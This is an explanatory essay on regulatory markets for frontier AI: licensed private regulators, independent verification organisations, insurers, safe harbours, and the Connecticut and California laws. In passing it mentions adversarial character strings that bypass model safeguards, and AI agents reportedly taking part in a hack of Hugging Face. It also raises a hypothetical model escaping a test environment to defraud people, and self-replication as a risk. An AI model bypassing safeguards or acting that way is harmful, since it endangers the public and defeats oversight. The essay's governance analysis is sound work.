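# Regulatory markets for AI: private auditors, standard-setters and insurers as overseers of frontier developers

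## What a regulatory market is and why it was proposed

In a regulatory market, firms must buy oversight from competing private regulators. The government sets the outcomes it wants, each stated as a number or a principle, and licenses regulators that can show they achieve them. A private regulator, which may be a company or a nonprofit, sets requirements for the firms that hire it, checks whether they comply and can penalise them. A firm may choose any licensed regulator and may switch to another. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest version of the proposal for artificial intelligence. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate.

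In a regulatory market for self-driving cars, for example, the government sets a ceiling on accident rates. A car maker signs a contract with one of several licensed regulators, perhaps the one whose demands cost least to meet. That regulator collects data from the cars, uses machine learning to find driving behaviour that raises the risk of a crash, and requires the car maker to address it. The government monitors the accident rates of each regulator's clients rather than writing rules about sensors or braking, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients crash too often.

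Hadfield and Clark work through a harder case for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The danger is that a terrorist group uses a model to make a biological weapon. The outcome would be high confidence that even the strongest known attacks on a model's safeguards do not make such a group more capable. Every frontier developer would have to buy red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, from a private regulator. Because bioweapon attacks, unlike crashes, are neither common nor easy to count, a panel of experts would have to judge whether a regulator's tests justify that confidence.

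### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark justify this indirect arrangement with two complaints about the alternatives. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that AI rules do not specify in enough detail how a developer's system must perform. Ordinary product rules do. In Canada, for example, a soft toy fails safety requirements if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. There is no comparable test for whether an AI system is "fair" or "robust". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of risky systems to identify, assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

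*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that hiring better civil servants would not be enough to oversee frontier AI. A government laboratory can buy a car and crash it, or read the patent on a machine, but most knowledge of frontier models is held as trade secrets by the companies that build them, and academics cannot afford to build their own. No settled science predicts how a new model will behave, either. Unequal funding widens the gap between government and industry. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) compared the roughly $6 billion that the US National Science Foundation spent on all its work in 2017 with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company alone spent on research and development that year. A regulatory market is meant to address these problems by requiring firms to buy oversight, which gives investors a reason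 to pay for inventing better kinds of it.

China complicates this argument because it has written precise rules for AI. A 2024 Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. Hadfield and Clark report these figures themselves and reply that nobody yet knows how the rules affect the systems' quality and cost. That is a fair reply, but the objection then becomes that governments don't know which numerical limits make people safer. A government that has to choose outcomes for a regulatory market will have the same problem.

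Most governments have left the missing detail to standard-setting organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body whose technical committees consist mostly of industry experts. Hadfield and Clark's second complaint is that this creates a democratic deficit, because people whom voters cannot remove decide how much risk the public should bear, and in return for what. They do not object to private standards as such. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for steam boilers, which had been blowing up on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so nobody needed to vote on it. ISO's 2021 report on bias in AI systems, by contrast, sets out statistical measures of bias, a subject that legislators, judges and juries handle elsewhere in the economy. No system can satisfy every measure of fairness at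 once, so the choice of measure affects who gains. The public also cannot easily scrutinise the committees' work. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

They would still object if consumer groups had seats on the committees, because they think private bodies should not make these decisions at all. Mueller and Yoo (2026) take nearly the opposite position in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They defend voluntary consensus standards, developed in open processes with many kinds of participants, as the most promising "second-best" approach when practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach.

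Much depends on whether the gravest AI risks are mainly technical problems, like boiler safety, or also require value judgments, like bias. Even preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon, which nobody wants, requires such judgments. Somebody must decide how small the chance has to be and how much legitimate biology a model may refuse to discuss to get it that small, and engineers have no special authority over those decisions.

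Regulatory markets were also proposed because they could work across borders without common rules, which countries rarely agree on. Each country would license the private regulators it trusted and judge them against outcomes it had set itself. A company could then operate in several countries by hiring one regulator licensed in all of them.

### What is old in the proposal and what is new

Most elements of a regulatory market already existed in other forms of regulation. Under prescriptive regulation, also known as command-and-control, a government writes detailed rules and punishes breaches. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Performance-based regulation sets a required result and lets each firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its own risks, plan for them and follow the plan. Hadfield and Clark classify almost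 all current Western approaches to AI as management-based. Governments also work through intermediaries, third parties such as certifiers or campaign groups that help to write, monitor or enforce rules.

A regulatory market fixes the required result, as performance-based regulation does, but an intermediary rather than the firm turns that result into technical requirements. Clark and Hadfield illustrate the change with Google. Europeans have a right to get some search results about themselves removed, and by 2016 Google's internal panels were judging close to 600 claims a day. In a regulatory market, Google would instead follow the procedures of an outside body, which Clark and Hadfield call Search Oversight Inc. If Google disliked those procedures, it could switch to a rival body, but it could not go without one.

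The closest existing equivalent may be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA has no competitor, and the agency approves its rules instead of judging it by outcomes. Hadfield wants several private regulators because rivals have to invest in better methods to keep their clients, and because a government can credibly threaten to shut a regulator down only if its clients can switch to another.

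Competition also looks like the most fragile part of the design. Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not strictness, because they must all achieve at least the outcome the government sets. If the government cannot tell whether they are achieving it, the cheapest regulator may be the laxest. The market would then slide into capture, in which regulators serve the firms they oversee instead of the public. Hadfield accepts that the model's integrity depends entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the private regulators. She argues that this is easier than regulating AI developers directly, because a government can judge results without knowing the right method and there would be fewer regulators than firms. Clark and Hadfield imagined a government overseeing five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

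That arithmetic does not apply to frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. Clark and Hadfield themselves warned that a field with two or three companies can hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators.

### From a book to model legislation

Hadfield first described the model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, as a response to the problems of regulating a global economy. She and Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint. Their worked example was commercial drones. Attackers can make image-recognition software label a panda a gibbon by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice, and private regulators would compete to make drones resistant to these attacks. Clark and Hadfield hoped that safety researchers would leave companies like OpenAI to found these regulators. They also suggested that an industry consortium could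 stand in for the government at first if no legislature acted. A new preprint followed in April 2023, and an article with the same title appeared in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. The 2026 article discusses frontier models and bioweapons instead of drones.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. Developers could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. These bodies would certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer would get a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some legal liability if it met a stated condition. The protection would cover tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) arising from a customer's misuse of the model. It would not cover a developer whose model escaped from a test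 environment and began defrauding people.

Ball's proposal responds to the weaknesses of lawsuits. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a swindler used the phone, and Ball sees AI as the same sort of platform, with far more uses. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and it is hard to name a harm that the maker of a general intelligence could not have foreseen. Judges and juries would also set the standard of care case by case, after the damage was done. The drawback of Ball's proposal is that developers can decline to take part. Hadfield and Clark would make participation mandatory, whereas under Ball's proposal, developers have reason to seek a certificate only if they fear the lawsuits it would prevent.

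Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom then turned his version into model legislation. Legislators have introduced bills based on Fathom's model in California, Ohio and Virginia, and Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot. In these texts, an independent verification organisation (IVO) is a government-approved body that assesses AI systems or developers. Under the model outlined in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed IVOs compete to verify systems against them, and companies opt in to earn a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Such an IVO does less than Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, which also sets its own requirements and can collect fines.

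By mid-2026 Fathom no longer wanted the whole scheme to be voluntary. It now holds that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, and optional for ordinary harm to people and property. It also says that a competitive marketplace suits optional verification better than compulsory verification. This is a notable concession, because a regulatory market by definition combines compulsion with competition. Industry money does not easily explain the change, because Fathom relies on philanthropic gifts and takes no corporate donations.

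### Who sets the bar, who checks and who bears the loss

Several terms in this debate are easily confused. An evaluation tests what a model does or can do, such as how often it complies with requests for weapon designs. An audit examines a developer or a model against stated criteria, and a third-party audit is one done by a body outside the developer. Certification is a formal statement that the criteria are met. Accreditation formally recognizes that an auditor or certifier is competent to do a given kind of work.

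An auditor who has never tested a model can still truthfully report that the developer followed its own safety plan. Fathom wants independent verification organizations (IVOs) to examine the models with their own tools, which it compares to running an independent crash test rather than checking the company's paperwork.

Private bodies can take on four different roles, and the proposals often combine them.

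| Role | Who sets the bar | Who checks | Who bears the loss if a model does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulator | The government sets the outcome; the private regulator sets the detailed requirements | The private regulator checks the developer, and the government checks the private regulator | The developer, as far as courts hold it liable, and otherwise the victims; the private regulator may lose its licence |
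| Third-party auditor | Whoever wrote the criteria: a legislature, a standards body or the developer | The auditor | The developer or the victims; the auditor mainly risks its reputation and any accreditation |
| Standard-setter | The standard-setter's committees | The developer itself, or an auditor it hires | The developer or the victims |
| Insurer | The insurer, through the price and conditions of the policy | The insurer, before and during the policy | The insurer, up to the most the policy pays; beyond that, the developer or the victims |

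AI Frontiers favours compulsory insurance over auditors whom developers choose and pay, because only the insurer has promised in advance to pay for the harm. But insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The insurer therefore has to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, or it will lose money. Ball's safe harbour also creates moral hazard, because it shifts the cost of a customer's misuse from the developer to the victims. With no insurer involved, the certifying body has to keep the developer careful, though it has none of its own money at stake in the harm.

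## Setting outcomes and licensing private regulators

A regulatory market has to begin with a statute. In Clark and Hadfield's drone example, the statute would create a government overseer, empower it to set outcomes and license private regulators, and require drone companies to hire a licensed regulator. It would probably also override other rules on the same subject, since a company that still had to follow older rules would gain little from the new system. Clark and Hadfield preferred a new agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, whose supervision of Boeing had gone badly.

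The agency then states its outcomes, and companies and nonprofits that want to become private regulators apply for licences. Each applicant must show that its methods achieve the outcomes. For drones, the evidence might include case studies, performance audits and data on how often attackers fool drones already in service. The agency licenses several applicants. The first licences might cover only one class of AI model, and a regulator could apply for a wider licence once it had shown that its methods worked on other classes.

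Each firm signs a contract with one of the licensed regulators. That contract, together with government authorisation, gives the regulator the power to impose requirements and collect fines. Under the rule as Hadfield describes it, a firm in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government, and a firm that hires no regulator or loses its good standing faces penalties. The licence therefore matters a great deal, because if a regulator asks too little of a developer and the developer complies, the government has to take the problem up with the regulator rather than the developer.

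The agency therefore keeps measuring results after it grants a licence. It can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it, and a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its clients at once.

The version now circulating among American legislators changes the last step. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, apply the cycle to independent verification organisations (IVOs). Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model legislation, so both writers are advocates. They want the government to define outcomes on subjects such as biological risk, child safety and autonomous replication (a model copying itself without permission), and to license several IVOs for each. Applicants submit plans showing that their methods are independent, credible and adequate. The government may revoke a licence if the plan proves misleading,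 if the IVO loses its independence or if technological change makes its methods obsolete. Bad results are not grounds for revocation, so an IVO with an honest plan and up-to-date methods could apparently keep its licence after models it had verified did serious harm. In the original design, the harm itself would count against the IVO.

### Numbers and principles

Hadfield and Clark give examples of outcomes stated as numbers and as principles, with ways for a government to check on the regulators.

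| Field | Outcome as a number | Outcome as a principle | How the government could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | A ceiling on accident rates or traffic congestion | Public confidence in road safety | Track accidents and congestion, and estimate each regulator's contribution |
| Banking | A threshold for consumers' access to credit | Traceable transactions; confidence in the stability of markets | Audit random samples of transactions for money laundering |
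| Drones with facial recognition | A ceiling on the likelihood that malicious users get into the software | Realistic consent from the people whom the drones recognise | Attack the algorithms or the data |

Numerical targets make it harder for a regulator to explain away a failure. Hadfield suggests requiring self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers do now, a comparison the public can understand. The outcomes are criteria for licensing regulators, and firms do not have to meet them directly, but the proposal leaves open whether a regulator must meet them on average or for every client. Suppose the ceiling is two crashes per million miles, and a regulator has two clients that drive equal distances, one with a rate of one and the other with a rate of three. The regulator's average is exactly two, which meets the ceiling, although one client is well over it. A government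 might accept that for crashes, but it could not accept an average for bioweapons, because one unsafe model is enough to cause a disaster.

A private regulator can also show good results by attracting careful clients. To estimate the regulator's own effect, a government would want to compare firms before and after they changed regulators, which would require a fair number of firms.

Principles can cover things that nobody knows how to quantify. Some draw on existing law. For hiring software, Hadfield proposes that a tool must not produce disparities between groups that would violate American employment law "if litigated fully and fairly". That is more definite than "fair", but to apply it, the agency has to predict the verdict in a hypothetical trial. Principles give the agency more discretion than numerical targets do, so a private regulator facing penalties has more to dispute.

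The licence sets a minimum level of safety, and regulators compete to meet it at lower cost. Safety is kept out of the competition because developers choose the regulator, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no part in the contract. Without a required minimum, developers would have little reason to pay for safety that mainly benefits strangers.

Besides the regulator's fee, developers bear the expense of meeting its requirements and any resulting loss of performance. For example, they can make a drone's vision software harder to fool by training it on images designed to fool it, but this is expensive and can make the drone worse at its ordinary work. A regulator that found a way to get the same protection with less loss of performance would win clients. With a language model, the equivalent might be a safeguard that stops a would-be poisoner without also refusing to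 help a biology student. The market exists to encourage this kind of invention, which is the best argument for having competition.

However, a minimum standard gives nobody a reason to exceed it. Clark and Hadfield suggested rewarding regulators that raise standards with either good publicity from the government's oversight reports or a period of exclusive access to part of the market. The first reward depends on customers caring about safety. The second would be awkward in a field with six customers, because reserving a third of the market for one regulator would mean requiring two developers to hire it.

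### Red-teaming for bioweapon risk

Hadfield and Clark chose red-teaming as their frontier example partly because developers already do it and pay outsiders for some of it. In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to examine whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. Developers have also turned to nonprofit research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Red-teaming takes skill in choosing testers and tests, as well as technical work such as training one model to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that bypass another model's safeguards when added to a question.

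The government would first announce when it expects to license red-teaming companies and the date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. This requirement would apply whether developers release their models for public download or keep them private. With early notice of the date, investors and donors would know that customers are coming. Hadfield and Clark expect that existing nonprofits would then either raise much more philanthropic money or become companies and seek investment. California has taken a similar step by passing a bill through its legislature, SB 813, that requires a state agency to certify IVOs by 1 January 2028 (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

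The government would next appoint an expert group to apply the general principle of "high confidence" in a model's safeguards to the toxins on an official American list of bioterror threats. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and which attacks are state of the art. It would give early guidance to companies thinking of applying, and base its first decisions on what the first applicants submitted.

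Nobody yet knows how to write good criteria, so Hadfield and Clark let them develop with experience. The group would re-examine licence holders fairly often at first, looking at their systems, technology and performance. Over time it would add qualitative requirements or specific metrics to the general principle. In the first year, a company might qualify by showing that it employed good biologists and skilled attackers and kept proper records. A few years later, the group might require it to find a given share of the weaknesses already known to government testers. This kind of standard has an important advantage over an accident rate because a private regulator can fail it before anyone has died.

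However, the principle compares what a terrorist group could do with the model against "baseline capabilities", without making clear whether that baseline includes earlier AI models. If it includes last year's models, each new model may pass by adding only a little, and ten small additions could amount to a large one. Hadfield states the outcome more precisely in her later article: a model must not raise the risk above that from existing methods and tools that do not involve AI, so the baseline does not rise with each release.

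A harder problem is that the expert group would mostly be judging methods. A government can count crashes without knowing how to prevent them, but nobody can observe "high confidence" in the same way. The group would have to ask how a company chose its attacks, how long it kept trying and whether its biologists knew enough to recognise a dangerous answer. To do that well, it would need much of the expertise that private regulators were hired to provide because government had too little of it. It also could not rely on settled tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

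The government could avoid part of this difficulty by attacking the models itself, as Hadfield and Clark propose for drones. A public team would try to get dangerous help from a model that a private regulator had passed, and the agency could count how often the team succeeded. At least one American state is preparing to test models directly. Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, reported that New York's research centre will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word.

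In most industries, a government that can spot-check companies would still need private regulators, because spot checks take far fewer people than full supervision. Tax authorities, for example, audit a small fraction of returns and rely on fear to keep the other filers honest. But there are so few frontier developers that a reasonable sample would include nearly all of them. The case for private regulators then depends on whether they would invent better tests than the government would.

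### Too few customers

Hadfield and Clark accept that competition between regulators can fail. There may be too few firms to support several regulators, one regulator may take too much of the market, switching regulators may cost firms too much, or the regulators may collude.

Frontier AI already has the first problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, both define a "large" frontier developer partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Two or three contracts with companies that size could support a regulator, but each contract would then be a large share of its income. If six developers of equal size shared three regulators, with two clients each, a regulator that offended one client would risk half its income. An inspection firm with two hundred clients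 would risk very little by offending one.

The main reply is a cap on market share, which works well enough in a large market but causes problems when there are only six developers. If there are three regulators and none may serve more than a third of the market, each serves two developers and is full, so no developer can switch unless another wants to move the opposite way. A cap of one half would free some places but would let two regulators take the whole market. Licensing a fourth regulator would also make room, but each would then have one and a half clients on average and less money for research. The cap also makes it harder to punish a regulator. If the government revoked one of the three licences, two developers would need new regulators, and the other two regulators would have no room for them.

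Careful design can do more about the problem of switching. Clark and Hadfield learned this from legal services in England and Wales, where since 2007 a public board has approved and supervised the bodies that regulate lawyers. In 2019 there were nine of these bodies, and they hardly competed. Most regulated people by professional title, so a solicitor who preferred the barristers' regulator would have had to train for a different profession. Legal businesses could switch more easily but made up only about a tenth of the market. Clark and Hadfield blame the lack of competition on the fact that nobody designed the system to create it, and think a designer who wanted competition could have fixed the problem fairly easily.

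For AI, Clark and Hadfield propose that a regulator should hand over a client's test sets and results when the client leaves. This would save the new regulator from starting again and, perhaps more valuably, stop a developer from escaping an embarrassing finding by changing regulators. But the old regulator has invested in the test sets, and its rivals would get them for nothing. Clark and Hadfield also expect regulators to keep some attacks secret from clients, so that developers cannot prepare for them, and every transfer would reveal those attacks to more people. With bioweapon tests, that is a security risk as well as a commercial one. A rule that transferred only the findings would probably suit frontier AI better, although the new regulator would then have to repeat some work or take it on trust.

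Even where the rules work, easy switching has a drawback, because developers can threaten to leave their regulator. A developer can make the same threat whether the regulator is wasteful or merely strict, so the government needs its own measurements to tell the two cases apart.

Hadfield and Clark rely on competition law to prevent collusion. It should deter three regulators from agreeing on prices in writing, but it is less useful against an unspoken understanding that none of them will examine a certain kind of risk too closely. Three firms serving the same six clients could reach that understanding without ever meeting. A law that permits several regulators also does not ensure that several will exist. Hadfield notes that the 1938 law that brought self-regulatory bodies into American securities regulation allowed for "one or more" of them in the over-the-counter market, where brokers trade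 outside an exchange. FINRA still ended up without a rival.

The more promising answer is for private regulators to find more customers. Regulators licensed in several countries could serve developers from all of them, though this adds few frontier firms because the same companies sell everywhere. A regulator could also work for the far larger number of businesses that build products on frontier models. If most of its income came from them, it could withstand losing a frontier developer as a client. Hadfield and Freedman's plan to license several IVOs for each kind of claim would instead divide the same few developers among more specialists, unless one organisation can hold licences for many kinds of claim.

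### Whether the government will check and punish

The cycle can also fail because of the government. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators may help developers cheat on the outcomes to win their business. Only the government can stop this, and it may lack the staff or money to do so, or prefer not to.

With six developers and three private regulators, the government saves little by overseeing the regulators instead of the companies. It still has to understand the same six models, now through the regulators' work, and it has to understand the regulators as well as the developers. Hadfield also argues that private regulators are more transparent, because they work under licence and the government can demand whatever data it needs. That is true, but a legislature can impose the same duty on developers. The government does benefit from being able to compare results from three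 rival regulators, because it can notice when one keeps finding fewer problems than the others.

Rival regulators may also report each other. Because the market is small, a regulator that exposed a competitor might gain two clients, a third of the market, if the cap allowed it. It would need evidence, and most of a competitor's work is confidential. But any red-teaming company can attack a model that is open to the public, and if it succeeds where the model's own regulator found nothing, it can show the government the result. The government could strengthen this check by paying for such findings, though the check would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. A regulator might also hesitate to become known as an informer, because its only possible customers are six companies that would all hear about it.

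Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and perhaps less. In her account, public officials already face campaign money, the prospect of industry jobs and more information than they can absorb, while a private regulator has its own income and expertise and loses everything if the government finds that it has failed or taken bribes. The argument is weaker because a regulatory market keeps the public agency, under the same politicians, and developers who cannot win over their private regulator can still lobby the agency that licenses it.

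The penalty that Hadfield relies on may also be too severe to use. Revoking a licence would immediately leave some of the world's most valuable companies without a regulator, and the government would have to choose between halting their business and letting them carry on unsupervised. Clark and Hadfield saw a similar problem with credit rating agencies. So many financial rules depended on the agencies that nobody believed a threat to withdraw their official status. Threats of conditions or suspensions are more believable. A government could forbid a failing regulator to take new clients, or give its existing clients ninety days to move. Those clients would need another regulator to move to, so the shortage of regulators would be a problem here too.

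Checking costs money. Stan reports that METR's investigation of a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own agents had taken part in the attack, and OpenAI supplied the access free. A public agency repeating such work would need either a budget or free access from the developer. Hadfield and Clark say their model cannot remove the need for public money, in-house experts and the political will to regulate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield used to direct, is sympathetic to the model. Its *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes a workshop in April 2024 at which 33 experts tried to turn the proposal into practical steps. Their report found that governments still needed clearer goals and stronger technical expertise, that licensing systems needed more development, and that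 pilot projects should test the approach.

A government can also intervene too much. After a frightening accident, legislators may start dictating details they had left to private regulators. With so few developers, an accident at one of them could be enough to cause this. Hadfield and Clark worry that developers who expect such intervention will not cooperate with a regulator that may soon lose its authority. Investors would hesitate to fund better tests for the same reason.

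## What the laws require and what a certificate is worth in court

American legislators have so far adopted only parts of a regulatory market. Connecticut and California have passed laws under which the state approves independent verification organisations (IVOs), but neither state requires developers to hire one. The Illinois legislature has passed a bill, SB 315, that would require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, would combine compulsory checks with licensed IVOs.

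| | Who approves the verifier | Must developers hire one? | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five | No | The Act has no rule on this | The department receives data and a yearly report from each IVO | A developer can use a verification as evidence in some private lawsuits |
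| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | No | The developer may pay market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result | Nobody has a right to them; the agency and the legislature get a yearly report on each IVO's methods | An audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer retains a third party | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer | The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency; the public gets a summary | The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the statute |
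| Great American AI Act (draft) | A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, twice a year, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer | The Center, which publishes combined findings | The Center can refer problems to the US Attorney General |

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut first created its pilot in SB 5, an online safety bill that became *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) in May. In the same session, legislators repealed that part and put a revised version into *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The revised pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, and the Department of Consumer Protection must pay for it out of whatever money it has available.

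An organisation that wants to become an IVO has to list the harms it means to prevent and the risks it will check for. For each risk, it proposes a definition of the acceptable level, metrics, a target for each metric, the data behind the target and a way to keep checking models after it has verified them. For example, one applicant that wants to verify that chatbots do not encourage self-harm might propose a limit of one harmful reply in 10,000 test conversations about suicide, while another proposes one in 1,000. The department could reject either proposal, but the Act sets no limit to compare them with, so it could also approve both.

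In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government would set that limit. In Connecticut, IVOs could compete on how much risk they tolerate, and a developer that disliked one IVO's limit could go to a more lenient one. The arrangement is easier to defend as an experiment, because nobody knows the right limit for most AI risks and the state may learn something from what five organisations propose. It will learn less if they use different metrics, because it cannot compare their results.

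The revision also loosened the state's control. Under SB 5, the department would have signed a memorandum of understanding with each IVO, and the memorandum had to define the programme's scope and set minimum standards for verification. The revision removed the memorandum, and each IVO now sets its own minimum standards. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two versions "substantially similar", which is true of most of the text but not of this change.

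Connecticut's consumer protection commissioner may suspend or remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This is tougher than Hadfield and Freedman's plan, which did not make bad results a ground for revoking a licence. Connecticut also requires IVOs to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment or intended use. Frontier developers update their models so often that these reassessments could become a large part of an IVO's work.

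The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. That is only fifteen months after the pilot starts, and in that time the department must take applications and approve IVOs, which must then find clients and verify their models. The evaluators will probably have much more to report about procedures than about harm.

### California's rules for auditors

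California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its sponsors had paired it with AB 1405, a bill to create a register of third-party AI auditors, but the final version of SB 813 takes effect whether or not AB 1405 becomes law. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and selection criteria for IVOs and to develop procedures for suspending them. The law sets no deadline for the agency to approve the first IVO.

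Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must then consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess in both operations and management. The ban on fees that depend on results rules out arrangements such as a bonus for a pass, but auditors still have a reason to please clients who might hire them again.

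SB 813 regulates auditors and sets no safety standard for AI systems. The July draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses, would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards. The minimum tier would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced tier would have been for systems that went substantially further and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill because the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would verify them. The enacted law has no commission and neither tier, so the state no longer sets the outcomes.

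Each year, an IVO must summarise its standards and methods for the agency and the legislature, and disclose changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security matters if it keeps the full text for five years. It does not have to report what it found, so a legislator could learn how an IVO tests for cyberattack risk without learning whether any model had failed.

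California settled for so little partly because its legislators had already tried and failed to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general. Neither that requirement nor similar ones in bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care became law. To explain why, the Assembly committee quoted a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups. They described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without comprehensive standards for audits or rules of professional conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how.

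If the committee is right, SB 813 is sensible groundwork for a later law that makes audits compulsory. But the business group TechNet opposed the July version because Connecticut and Ohio were working on different schemes, so developers might face incompatible requirements. The Chamber opposed it unless amended, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough to oversee standards for health care, finance, infrastructure and everything else that uses AI. The final law meets the Chamber's objection by replacing the commission with the agency and its working groups. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies' engineers will help shape the criteria for their own auditors.

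### What a certificate is worth in court

Because neither state compels anyone to hire an IVO, a developer will pay for one only if it gets something in return. Ball proposed legal protection, and California's bill initially offered it too. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from any model that stopped meeting their requirements. If a model injured someone or damaged property while certified, a court would presume that the developer had exercised reasonable care, but the plaintiff could rebut that presumption with evidence.

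Suppose a hacker uses a certified model to disable the safety controls in a factory, the factory burns down and its owner sues the developer for negligence. The owner has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. With the presumption, the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the owner produced evidence strong enough to outweigh the certificate. Most of that evidence, such as test results, internal warnings and records of safeguards that managers rejected, would be in the developer's files. An owner who could not get those files early might have to drop the case or settle for a small sum.

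The argument for such a shield is that a voluntary scheme needs a reward large enough to attract developers. For example, a developer might expect lawsuits of this kind to cost it $10 million a year on average, and certification to cost $3 million. A presumption that halved the cost of lawsuits would save $5 million, so the developer would buy the certificate. If the presumption cut the cost by only a tenth, it would save $1 million, and the developer would not buy the certificate. A shield also gives the certifier some power, because a developer that ignores its demands can lose both the certificate and the protection. Ball argued that developers would also know in advance what standard of care they had to meet.

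But much of the money that the developer saves would otherwise have gone to injured people. They might still be better off if certification prevented enough injuries, but nobody has shown that AI certification does. The early bill would have reduced victims' chances of compensation before the state knew whether certification made models safer. It would also have let a lenient certifier sell the same protection as a strict one, unless the attorney general could tell them apart. Fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no certifier has thought to test for, and the presumption would have weakened that reason. These objections seem decisive for now, but they would be much weaker if somebody could show that certified models do less harm.

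Both states abandoned the idea. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), a Senate amendment removed a "safe harbor program" from SB 5 and added the verification pilot. California lawmakers removed the presumption from their bill when they replaced the earlier certifying bodies with IVOs. In July the Assembly committee proposed a much weaker rule, which became law with small changes. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

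The new rule adds little to ordinary negligence law. American courts already generally allow a defendant to show that it followed industry customs or standards, but the jury can still find it careless. The rule may only save the parties an argument over whether the jury should hear about the audit.

Lawyers will also argue over the rule's wording. It covers the fact of an audit, whatever the result, so an injured person may be able to use it too. If an auditor warned of a flaw and the developer released the model anyway, the audit could do the developer more harm than good. The auditor does not have to be an IVO, which removes one reason to become or hire one.

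It is also unclear which standards count, now that no commission will write any. When the agency sets its criteria for IVOs, it must "identify and consider" existing standards, which may come from companies that develop AI. A developer could argue that an audit against a standard written by its own industry qualifies. A jury might not be persuaded, but the statute gives the judge little guidance on whether the argument is right. Failing to comply with a standard, however, does not by itself make a developer liable.

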